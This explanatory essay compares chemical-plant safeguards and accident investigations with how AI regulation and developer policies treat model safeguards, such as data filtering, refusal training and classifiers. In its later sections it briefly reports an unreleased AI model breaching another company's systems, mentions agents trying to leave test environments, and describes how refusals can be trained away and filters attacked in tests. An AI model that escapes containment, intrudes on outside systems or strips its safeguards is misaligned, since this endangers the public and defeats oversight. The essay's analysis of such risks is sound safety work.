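Engineers rate a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. A value of 0.01 means one failure in 100 emergencies. To judge whether a plant has enough safeguards, engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies these probabilities. If a hose splits once in ten years, and the scrubber that should catch the gas fails one time in 100, gas escapes about once in 1,000 years. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates the method's general use from a textbook published in 2001.

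That textbook, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering organization, rates dikes and blast walls. Engineers rate instrumented shutdowns, in which sensors and a controller automatically close valves or stop pumps, on a scale of four safety integrity levels.

| Safeguard | Type | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Dike | Passive | 0.01 |
| Blast wall | Passive | 0.001 |
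| Instrumented shutdown, level 1 | Active | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| Instrumented shutdown, level 2 | Active | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| Instrumented shutdown, level 3 | Active | 0.001 to 0.0001 |
| Instrumented shutdown, level 4 | Active | 0.0001 to 0.00001 |

The figures for shutdowns are targets, and designers calculate whether a particular system meets them. For a simple system with one sensor and one valve, the calculation is roughly:

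$$P = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The probability that a safeguard fails on demand is roughly P = λT/2, where λ is the number of hidden failures per year and T is the number of years between tests. The formula divides by 2 because a failure that happens at a random time between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. If a valve sticks once in 50 years and workers test it every year, P is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. If they test the same valve every ten years, P rises to about 0.1.

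Nobody can test a dike by bursting a full tank inside it, so the figures for barriers rest on less direct evidence. The textbook gives a range of 0.01 to 0.001 for both dikes and blast walls, based on the literature and industry practice, and uses a round number from that range. It assumes adequate design and proper inspection and maintenance, so the 0.01 for a dike is a planning value for a well-kept one. A neglected dike could perform much worse.

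*Reduce toxic hazards using passive mitigation*, a paper by consultants at ERM-Four Elements, gives the usual case for barriers, that engineers consider passive methods more reliable because they have no mechanical requirements. That is a sensible presumption, but on the figures above a level 3 shutdown is more reliable than a dike. The comparison slightly favors the shutdown, because its calculation covers wear and hidden faults but mostly leaves out explosions that cut the cables.

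A single probability is less useful for a water spray, because a spray can start on time and still catch only part of the gas. Assessing a spray also requires a figure for how much gas it removes, and the accidents below give two very different figures.

These accidents aren't enough to calculate failure rates, because nobody counts the times a scrubber catches a leak or a dike holds a spill. Most of the cases come from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates serious accidents, so failures are bound to be overrepresented. The reports are much better evidence of how safeguards fail. The safeguards failed because somebody switched them off or neglected them, they lost power, or the accident exceeded what they were designed for.

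### Losing power

The refinery fire in Philadelphia on June 21, 2019, is close to the accident the EPA had in mind in 1996. The refinery's alkylation unit used hydrofluoric acid. It had water cannons to wash escaping acid out of the air and a system to drain the acid into a separate drum. The CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022) describes what happened to both systems.

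At about four in the morning a corroded pipe elbow burst and released a cloud that was mostly propane, with about 2.5 percent acid. When the cloud ignited two minutes later, the control system lost contact with the water pumps. Nine seconds after that, the unit's backup power supply failed too. The control room operator tried to start the pumps at 4:12, but they didn't respond. A shift supervisor in firefighting gear had to turn one on by hand, about 40 minutes into the release.

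The company estimated that 5,239 pounds of acid escaped from the equipment and that the water caught 1,968 pounds, or about 38 percent. The CSB knew of no harm offsite from the acid. Federal modelers estimated that concentrations beyond the fence stayed at a few parts per billion or less, partly because the wind was light and the cloud caught fire before it could drift far. The CSB warned that different weather or terrain could have produced a dangerous concentration offsite.

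The draining system worked. The operator triggered it after the fire started, and it moved about 339,000 pounds of acid to the drum, some 65 times as much as escaped. But it is also an active system, because somebody has to open its valves, and a fire could have disabled it as easily as the water pumps. The EPA lets companies count neither system in their worst-case calculations. The Philadelphia accident is a good reason to distrust active safeguards, but one of them probably prevented a disaster there.

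The refinery's acid also contained a mist-reducing additive, like the one the EPA declined to count as passive mitigation. The CSB went to court to get ExxonMobil's data on a similar mixture at its refinery in Torrance, California. The 1999 documents predicted that the mixture would cut the airborne acid by 50 percent in an open break and by 89 percent if a shroud or other barrier surrounded the leak. By that estimate, if a pipe carrying 20,000 pounds of acid burst in the open, about 10,000 pounds would still get into the air. The additive can't fail to start, but an operator would still want the water to reduce the remaining airborne acid.

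A loss of power caused the accident at the Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas. The plant stored organic peroxides, which break down and catch fire unless they stay cold. DCReport's *Fire After Hurricane Flooding Was Avoidable, Safety Board Concludes* lists the plant's safeguards: refrigerated warehouses, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen as another source of cooling, and refrigerated trailers.

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant to a level higher than its equipment was designed for. According to the CSB, the water knocked out the power, the backup power, the refrigeration and some of the standby trailers. Workers loaded the peroxides into trailers and took all but three to higher ground. The CSB found that they couldn't move those three, which flooded and failed. More than 350,000 pounds of peroxide burned in three fires. More than 200 residents had to stay away from home for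 a week, and 21 people sought medical attention.

The investigators called this a common mode of failure, meaning that one event could disable every backup. Four backups that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but a flood that disables all four makes them fail together every time it comes. A flood map revised in 2007 had put part of the Crosby site in the 100-year flood plain, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 percent in any year, and the rest in the 500-year plain. Three of the four key issues listed in the CSB's *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018) concern flooding. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional institution, concluded that such plants may need several independent layers of protection.

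The passive remedy at Crosby would have been to raise the generators and refrigeration above the flood, since a dike around the peroxides would not have kept them cold. But a raised platform also has a design height, which a higher flood could exceed.

### Neglect and misuse

On November 17, 2003, the scrubber at DPC Enterprises in Glendale, Arizona, failed because it ran out of the chemical that absorbs chlorine, even though it had power and its pump was running.

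The company moved chlorine from railcars into smaller containers. Gas that escaped during the transfers went to one of two scrubbers, where a caustic soda solution absorbed it and turned into bleach. The company sold the bleach to customers who wanted it to contain only 0.2 to 0.5 percent caustic, but a scrubber works best with more than 8 percent. Because the company used the same tank for safety and production, meeting the sales specification brought the scrubber close to failure with every batch.

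The CSB's *Chlorine Release* (2007) describes a scrubber that started its batch at 21 percent caustic and was down to 1.6 percent by seven in the morning. Operators began filling a road trailer shortly after nine. At about 10:15 an alarm sounded at the level where the written procedure required them to stop the chlorine, but an operator silenced it and went back to other work. Another alarm sounded shortly after eleven, and a green cloud formed around the scrubber while the operator was fetching a container for a sample.

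Once the caustic was gone, the bleach began to decompose and give off chlorine. The emergency shutdown worked and closed its valves, but closing them couldn't stop the reaction already under way in the tank. Five residents and 11 police officers sought medical help, and authorities told people in about 2,500 homes to leave.

The CSB estimated that the dangerous concentration extended about 0.4 miles, over an area with roughly 750 residents. In very stable air, which the EPA's worst case assumes, it could have extended 1.3 miles, over an area with nearly 30,000 residents.

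None of the four alarms shut off the chlorine, so the only protection was the procedure. Staff had gradually stopped following it, and the operators didn't know that filling a trailer was one of the high-flow jobs that required them to stop early. The CSB thought the plant relied too much on people and suggested adding active equipment: an automatic shutoff, a second scrubber downstream, or automatic injection of fresh caustic.

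The same report ranks passive safeguards as the most reliable, followed by active safeguards and then procedures. It gives no failure figures, and its examples of passive safeguards are smaller inventories and less toxic chemistry, which the EPA classes separately as inherently safer. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that dikes in particular are more reliable than active safeguards.

Other active systems were not working before an accident began. At Mobil's refinery in Torrance in November 1987, too much hydrofluoric acid flowed into a vessel that removes acid from propane. Nobody noticed because several controllers and alarms were not working, and the vessel failed and exploded. At another DPC site, in Festus, Missouri, a transfer hose burst in 2002, the remotely operated emergency valves did not close, and 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped.

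Passive equipment, which in the EPA's terms includes pipe walls, also decays, often where nobody checks. The pipe elbow that burst in Philadelphia had been in place since about 1973. Corrosion had thinned its wall from 0.322 inches to 0.011 inches at the thinnest point, and the refinery should have replaced it at 0.180 inches. Inspectors measured 141 points on that section of piping, but none was on the elbow, whose steel contained more nickel and copper than its neighbors' and corroded faster.

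### Accidents larger than the design

In October 1987 a crane at Marathon's refinery in Texas City tipped over while lifting heavy equipment above a vessel of hydrofluoric acid. The load cut two pipes on the vessel and released 30,000 to 53,000 pounds of the acid. The crane also damaged a sprinkler meant for this kind of release, and the accident cut the power to the warning siren. About 4,000 people evacuated, and more than 1,000 went to hospitals with burns and irritation. The EPA's survival test is meant to cover cases like this, where no amount of testing would have kept the sprinkler working.

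An active system can also become less reliable as an emergency goes on. During a 2009 fire at CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, the water for the sprays nearly ran out on the first day. About eleven and a half hours after the first release, firefighters began pumping seawater from the ship channel, but transfer hoses burst and two pump engines failed. The company reported that the sprays captured about 42,000 pounds of acid and missed 30 pounds. The CSB disputed this and calculated that about 4,000 pounds had probably escaped capture. By that estimate, the sprays still caught about 90 percent of the acid, compared with 38 percent in Philadelphia, where they started 40 minutes late.

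A well-documented failure of a passive barrier is the 2019 fire at Intercontinental Terminals in Deer Park, Texas, where 15 tanks of 80,000 barrels each stood inside one containment wall. According to the CSB's *Storage Tank Fire at Intercontinental Terminals Company, LLC (ITC) Terminal* (2023), a pump leaked a mixture of naphtha and butane for about half an hour before the mixture ignited on March 17. The tank had no gas detectors and no valves that workers could close remotely. The fire spread to the rest of the group and burned for three days.

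The wall met the fire code's requirements for height and capacity. It was designed to hold the contents of the largest single tank, plus any margin the builders had allowed. During the fire, it had to hold liquid from many tanks along with firefighting water and foam. Engineers hired by the CSB estimated that up to four feet of water had stood behind the wall for days, and that it had probably soaked the soil and increased the sideways pressure. On March 22, two days after crews put out the fire, part of the wall gave way, leaving a gap about ten feet wide. Between 470,000 and 523,000 barrels of chemicals, foam and dirty water reached the bayou beside the terminal, roughly six times the capacity of one tank. The authorities closed seven miles of the Houston Ship Channel.

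Before it failed, the wall also helped the fire spread. The enclosure lacked the internal walls that the fire code required between tanks, and its floor sloped toward drains on the south side. Burning liquid floated on the water and ran past one tank after another. A 1974 loss-control bulletin had called shared dikes "the greatest single factor in determining the size of a loss." The one fixed water nozzle that could reach the leaking pump had to be turned on by hand, and fire had engulfed it by the time responders arrived.

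It is debatable how far this counts against the EPA's credit for dikes. The wall held for five days, and the worst-case calculation mostly covers the first minutes or hours of a release, when a dike keeps the pool small. No one was injured, though the city told residents to stay indoors because of benzene in the air. The Risk Management Program also didn't cover the tank, because the rule exempts some flammable mixtures. But an operator who read the survival test loosely, as requiring a dike to withstand the contents of one tank, would have passed this wall.

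A barrier can also be useless from the start if its designers misjudge the substance. Until 1986 the refining industry believed that pressurized hydrofluoric acid would form a pool when it spilled, which dikes could hold. Then several companies and a government laboratory released some in the Nevada desert, and it formed a vapor cloud. A later industry program found that fences and open-topped enclosures lowered the concentration about 100 meters downwind but did little at 500 to 3,000 meters, where a plant's neighbors are more likely to be.

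Some passive barriers have worked in accidents. In 2008 a vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, and debris struck the steel blanket around a 6,700-gallon tank of methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal. The tank was undamaged. Nobody had to activate the blanket, and there would have been no time to do so. At the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, a hydrofluoric acid tank escaped damage by luck. Debris from an explosion flew about 200 feet and punctured a steel asphalt tank, but missed the acid tank, which was about 150 feet from the blast.

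### Which causes passive design removes

| Cause | Active systems | Passive equipment | Does passive design remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off, neglected or misused | Glendale 2003, Torrance 1987 | Corroded elbow, Philadelphia 2019 | Only in part |
| Lost power or control signals | Philadelphia 2019, Crosby 2017 | None | Yes |
| Accident exceeded the design | Texas City 1987, Corpus Christi 2009, Crosby 2017 | Containment wall, Deer Park 2019 | No |

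Passive design completely removes only the second cause, but the accidents at Philadelphia and Crosby show that this matters a good deal. A plant can also harden its active systems. The CSB recommended that refineries protect the cables and backup supplies of their acid safeguards from fire and flying debris. This would make a failure like Philadelphia's less likely, but an inspector would have to judge how much less.

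Neglect can weaken both passive and active safeguards, but to different degrees. A wall doesn't use up a chemical or need an operator to respond to an alarm, and it usually deteriorates over years, while an operator can turn off a pump in seconds.

The third cause is that a safeguard runs out of capacity, as when a dike fills up, a scrubber runs out of caustic or a water tank empties. This has little to do with energy and more to do with how large an accident the designers planned for, which the EPA's survival test does not specify.

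### Open drains, open doors and inspection

People can defeat a barrier without damaging its structure. A dike leaks if workers open its drain valve after a storm and forget to close it. The EPA's guidance describes a 20,000-pound bromine tank with a dike ten feet square. If somebody had left a two-inch drain open at the bottom of that dike, a full spill would run out in about half an hour, by the standard formula for flow through an opening. On flat ground, it would spread into a wide pool that, at its peak, gave off about three-quarters as much vapor as an undiked spill. The true worst-case distance would be much closer to the 14 miles for an undiked tank than to the 2.7 miles in the operator's plan.

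An open door also reduces the protection a building provides. If somebody props open the door of the chlorine room on a hot day, the distance rises from 2.2 miles back toward 3.0, and the house 2.6 miles away could be inside the circle again.

An inspector can see some of these problems, such as cracks, gaps, missing internal walls and an open valve. At Deer Park, an inspector could have seen that there were no walls between the tanks. The danger from the load of several days' firefighting water would have been much harder to spot, and even the engineers who studied the collapse had no design documents to work from. An inspector also sees the drain valve only as it is on the day of the visit. A lock on the valve and a log of each draining give better evidence, although both also depend on people.

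Active systems need a different kind of inspection, which is easy to do badly. In June 2002, 17 months before the release in Glendale, a manager from DPC's corporate safety group audited the site in one day with a checklist. The manager, whose own group had written the procedures, found the procedures, training and safety information accurate and up to date. A better audit would have included comparing the production logs with the written rules, or watching a trailer being filled. It might well have revealed that operators kept the chlorine flowing when they should have stopped it.

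If a dike qualifies a process for Program 1, the EPA's compliance audits no longer apply to it, so the dike's drain valve may get less attention than before.

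## Do today's AI rules give credit for safeguards?

A safeguard can't move an AI model into a lighter regulatory class under the EU's AI Act or under the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take a similar approach in their own safety policies. They judge how dangerous a model could be without its safeguards, and count the safeguards only when deciding whether and how to release it.

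An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text and other data. Governments and developers worry that the most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests or the answers to them with filters, and limiting who may use the model.

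### The EU's systemic-risk class

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text as amended to July 2026. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a smaller model that it considers equivalent.

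A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue in that notification that, exceptionally, the model doesn't present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". On its face, that wording might cover safeguards, since a developer could claim that a tendency to refuse dangerous requests is one of the model's characteristics.

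The European Commission (2025) rejected that reading in its July guidelines. Under them, mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for leaving the class, because the model still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The safeguards count toward that duty instead. To leave the class, the developer must show that the model is less capable than it appears, using evidence such as test results, the model's size and how it was trained. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

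The list of acceptable evidence includes how the developer selected the training data, so a developer that left out dangerous material could cite this as a reason the model can do less. The EPA made a similar distinction with the refinery's acid additive, which could change the calculation without counting as a barrier. The argument probably wouldn't get a leading model out of the class, though, because the test compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A model that knew no virology but matched its rivals at everything else would presumably stay in.

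The rules have a small gap for models that the Commission designates itself. From six months after designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and the guidelines don't repeat the exclusion of mitigations for these requests. But the Commission must use a set list of criteria, mostly about size, capabilities and number of users, and safeguards would not fit easily among them.

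The guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, so a company could argue in court that a safeguard is a specific characteristic. Meanwhile, the Commission will enforce its own interpretation, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### When an EU developer changes its safeguards

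A systemic-risk model gets no credit for its safeguards, so it stays in the class if its developer weakens one. The developer must still assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model exists. If the Commission has let a model out of the class, the developer must notify the Commission again after a substantial change in any of the facts behind that decision. The EPA's rule is looser, since many changes at a plant can wait until the next five-year review.

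Many developers follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary 2025 document that offers one way to show compliance. Its safety chapter asks them to define risk tiers by what a model can do, then decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. They must update their report to the Commission's AI Office if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, as they presumably would after removing an important filter.

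The rules are weaker when somebody else removes the safeguards. A company that modifies another's model takes on the developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25, and training a model to stop refusing requests usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission's guidelines mention systemic risk separately, so it has some room to act against a company that removes safeguards with little computing. They also imply that the original developer should foresee the effects of small modifications.

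### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones. *SB 53* (2025), GovBuddy's copy of the law, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure, including those the developer uses to modify the model later. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

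Neither number depends on what the model can do or how well the developer protects it, and SB 53 has no procedure for arguing that a model above the line is harmless. The EPA's threshold quantities also ignore safeguards, but a chemical plant above them must then do a worst-case calculation. California has no equivalent calculation and sorts developers only by revenue.

The law addresses safeguards afterwards, by requiring a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must describe how the developer chooses safeguards and how it reviews whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards, but the developer must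 follow its own framework or face civil penalties.

New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same computing and revenue thresholds. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there. They must renew it every two years, when the model changes owner, and after certain material changes, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

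Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. In an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits start in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and has sound internal controls. This is closer to the EPA's compliance audits than to a test of the safeguards, because an auditor could find that a developer had faithfully followed a weak framework.

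In all three states, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty applies only to changes in the framework, and a developer can sometimes change its safeguards without changing the framework. If the framework commits the developer to filtering questions about biological weapons, the developer can't drop the filter without revising the framework or violating it. But if the framework commits it only to "appropriate safeguards", the developer could drop the filter and arguably have nothing to publish.

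Two requirements partly limit this. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, although its own framework describes how it decides what is substantial. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it can't keep advertising a filter it has removed.

### How the companies sort their models

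These laws hold developers to their own frameworks, so it matters how those frameworks treat safeguards. Each of the three companies defines dangerous levels of capability and ties them to protections.

| Company and policy | What sets the level | What safeguards do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones | They must reduce the risk enough before release, and for Critical models during development too |
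| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a greater risk of severe harm if nobody took measures to reduce it | The company reviews whether they reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (versions before February 2026) | Capability thresholds, such as substantial help with making biological weapons | A model that crossed a threshold needed a stronger set of protections |

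The tests follow from these definitions. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools attached. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, testers were to assume that outsiders might get around the safeguards or steal the model, and to test it without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

OpenAI used to give safeguards something closer to credit. The first version of its framework, from 2023, gave each model one risk score before safeguards and another after them, and OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was "medium" or lower. A dangerous model with good filters could end up with a low score. The 2025 version, introduced in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, replaced these scores with the two capability levels. OpenAI can still approve a release because of a model's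 safeguards, but they no longer change its level. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the new version as clearer than the old one about how tests relate to safeguards.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

The simplest reason is that refusals hide what a model can do. A model that declines every question about hacking scores zero on a hacking test, however capable it is. Testers need to measure that capability because users keep finding ways around refusals, and a thief who copied the model could run it without the developer's filters.

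Counting safeguards when setting a model's risk level would also be circular. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking exercises with its safeguards off and only 2 with them on. If the lower score determined its risk level, the model would look harmless, and the developer would no longer have to maintain the safeguards that kept the score low. Letting a scrubber move a process into Program 1 would create the same problem at a chemical plant.

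Testing a model without safeguards resembles the EPA's 1993 proposal, which gave no credit for any barrier. Developers could object, as commenters did then, that the result is unrealistic, since most users will only use the model with its filters on. The objection is weaker here because the result is used only to decide how much protection the model needs, and the release decision then takes that protection into account.

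That decision requires the kind of checking that the EPA wanted to avoid at tens of thousands of chemical sites. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so detailed review is more practical. For now, though, the companies do most of this review themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

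A test without safeguards can also underestimate a model's abilities. Testers may lack the time, tools or skill to bring out everything it can do, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Companies can allow for this by treating a model as dangerous before they are sure, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this judgment to the company's own tests over the previous few days and to expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1 after more tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without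 a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The company released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, first to approved organizations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model.

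These safeguards made the release possible under OpenAI's framework, but they didn't lower Astra's level. OpenAI described the model as Critical on the day of release, with the new protections in place. Under a rule that credited every safeguard, OpenAI could have argued that the version most people use, with the strongest capabilities held back, belonged at High or below. Customers might have received the same product, but OpenAI would no longer have had to protect the model to the Critical standard inside the company.

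That would have been a serious loss, because a model can do damage before its release. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Limits on customers can't prevent or contain an accident inside the laboratory. Chemical plants have no close parallel to this problem, because they can calculate how far gas would travel in the EPA's worst case without releasing any.

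The case is less reassuring about who makes these decisions, because OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, applied it to its own model, and judged its own safeguards good enough. To its credit, it reached an inconvenient conclusion about the level and published it before the release. Its judgment of the safeguards is harder for outsiders to check.

### How firm the company policies are

Companies can rewrite these policies, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. OpenAI said that in such a case it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

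Even without a rewrite, the standard is loose. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary on the 2025 version objected that it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and concluded that the document wasn't much of a commitment. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the Astra release shows that the levels do affect what the company does.

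In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the document in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026. Its earlier policy had included a pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones could set the pace. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

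The argument has some merit, but accepting it makes the commitment depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 change has the same weakness. Companies will be under the most pressure to use these exceptions when several of them are close to releasing dangerous models.

State law now makes the policies somewhat more binding. California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026, so breaking one can lead to a penalty. But a developer can still weaken a framework it finds too strict, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The operator of the water works can't change the assumptions in the worst-case scenario. Only the EPA can, and it must propose the change and take public comments first.

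## Which AI safeguards can a developer not switch off?

A company that runs its own AI model can remove nearly every safeguard now in use, often by changing a setting. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest to reverse, because the company would have to train the model on the missing material. Limits built into AI chips might constrain a developer that wants to remove them, but researchers have only proposed them so far.

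### Three separate questions

The EPA gives credit for a barrier that needs no energy input and survives the accident. A dike passes both tests, yet its owner can knock a gap in it. This matters less at a chemical plant, because removing a dike takes time and leaves a hole that an inspector can see. An AI developer can turn off a filter in seconds, and nobody outside the company may notice. For AI it helps to ask three questions about each safeguard:

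- Does anything besides the model itself have to keep working for the safeguard to work?
- Does the safeguard still work during the event it guards against?
- Can the developer, or anyone else who holds the model, remove it without another party's consent?

The EPA's energy test needs some adapting for AI, because every model runs on electricity, so a power failure stops both the model and the danger. The adapted test should be whether the safeguard can stop while the model keeps running, as a scrubber can stop while gas is still escaping.

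The event also varies. A user may be determined to get dangerous help, a thief may have a copy of the model, or an AI agent (a model that can run programs and take other actions) may try to leave its test environment.

Whether a safeguard needs energy doesn't determine whether its owner can disable it. Under the EPA's definitions, a dike is passive because it works without energy, but its owner can remove it. A limit built into a chip is active because it needs power and working software, but the chip's owner may have no way to turn it off.

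### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model learns most of its facts from its training text, so a developer can try to keep a subject out of the model by removing documents about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

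Their software searched the training text for terms linked to dangerous biology and flagged any document with two or more of them. In the strictest version, the team dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing that went into training.

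The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice exam about related but harmless biology, not on whether they could help build a weapon. They first removed questions that a model could answer by guessing cleverly. On the original four-choice exam, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. On a harder version that showed one answer choice at a time, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

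The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens, or word fragments, of related scientific text. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps. The team tested two of these for comparison, and even harmless extra training on encyclopedia text quickly undid them, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

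O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect a shortage of good material to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the exam and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. The developer faces much less of a shortage, because it already had to find the dangerous documents to remove them. The experiment doesn't show how much training would restore the knowledge, but a developer with the discarded files could presumably restore it eventually, or train its next model without the filter.

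Filtering also fails when somebody gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes harmful topics, largely made up for this weakness, although no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The researchers add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. They also suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. That would help legitimate scientists, but it would also let the company switch the filtered capability on and off.

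Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts but much less well for attitudes. When other teams removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Filtering probably suits biology better than computer security, where an attacker's skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

The biggest doubt is whether the results would hold at larger scale, because these models were small and weak by commercial standards. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their own data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

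### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so nothing else has to run for it to work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on its Claude Fable 5.1 model, describes a test of the model without the extra filters that protect the public version. Anthropic sent it harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas and counted how often the answer gave no help with the harm.

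| How Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The model with no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| The model on Anthropic's website, with standing instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The model without instructions gave some help about 11 times as often as the website version. Anthropic grades these answers strictly and flagged many that discouraged the harm but included practical details. Still, a good part of the website version's safety comes from instructions that the company can edit at any time.

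Anyone who can change a model's weights can undo its refusals with a few hundred steps of further training. The developer may not need this extra training. Anthropic's report mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model that exists during training and has no safeguards, and the company uses a model of this kind to attack its own filters in tests.

### Filters on requests and answers

These filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that flag dangerous-looking exchanges. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percent in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. It also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, a large expense for a company with millions of users.

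*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version with two stages. The first is a check on the model's internal signals, which takes very little computing and covers every exchange. The second is a fuller classifier that Anthropic built from one of its small models. The system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and its computing overhead was 3.5 percent of the previous generation's. Testers found no single technique that got answers to all eight of their dangerous questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

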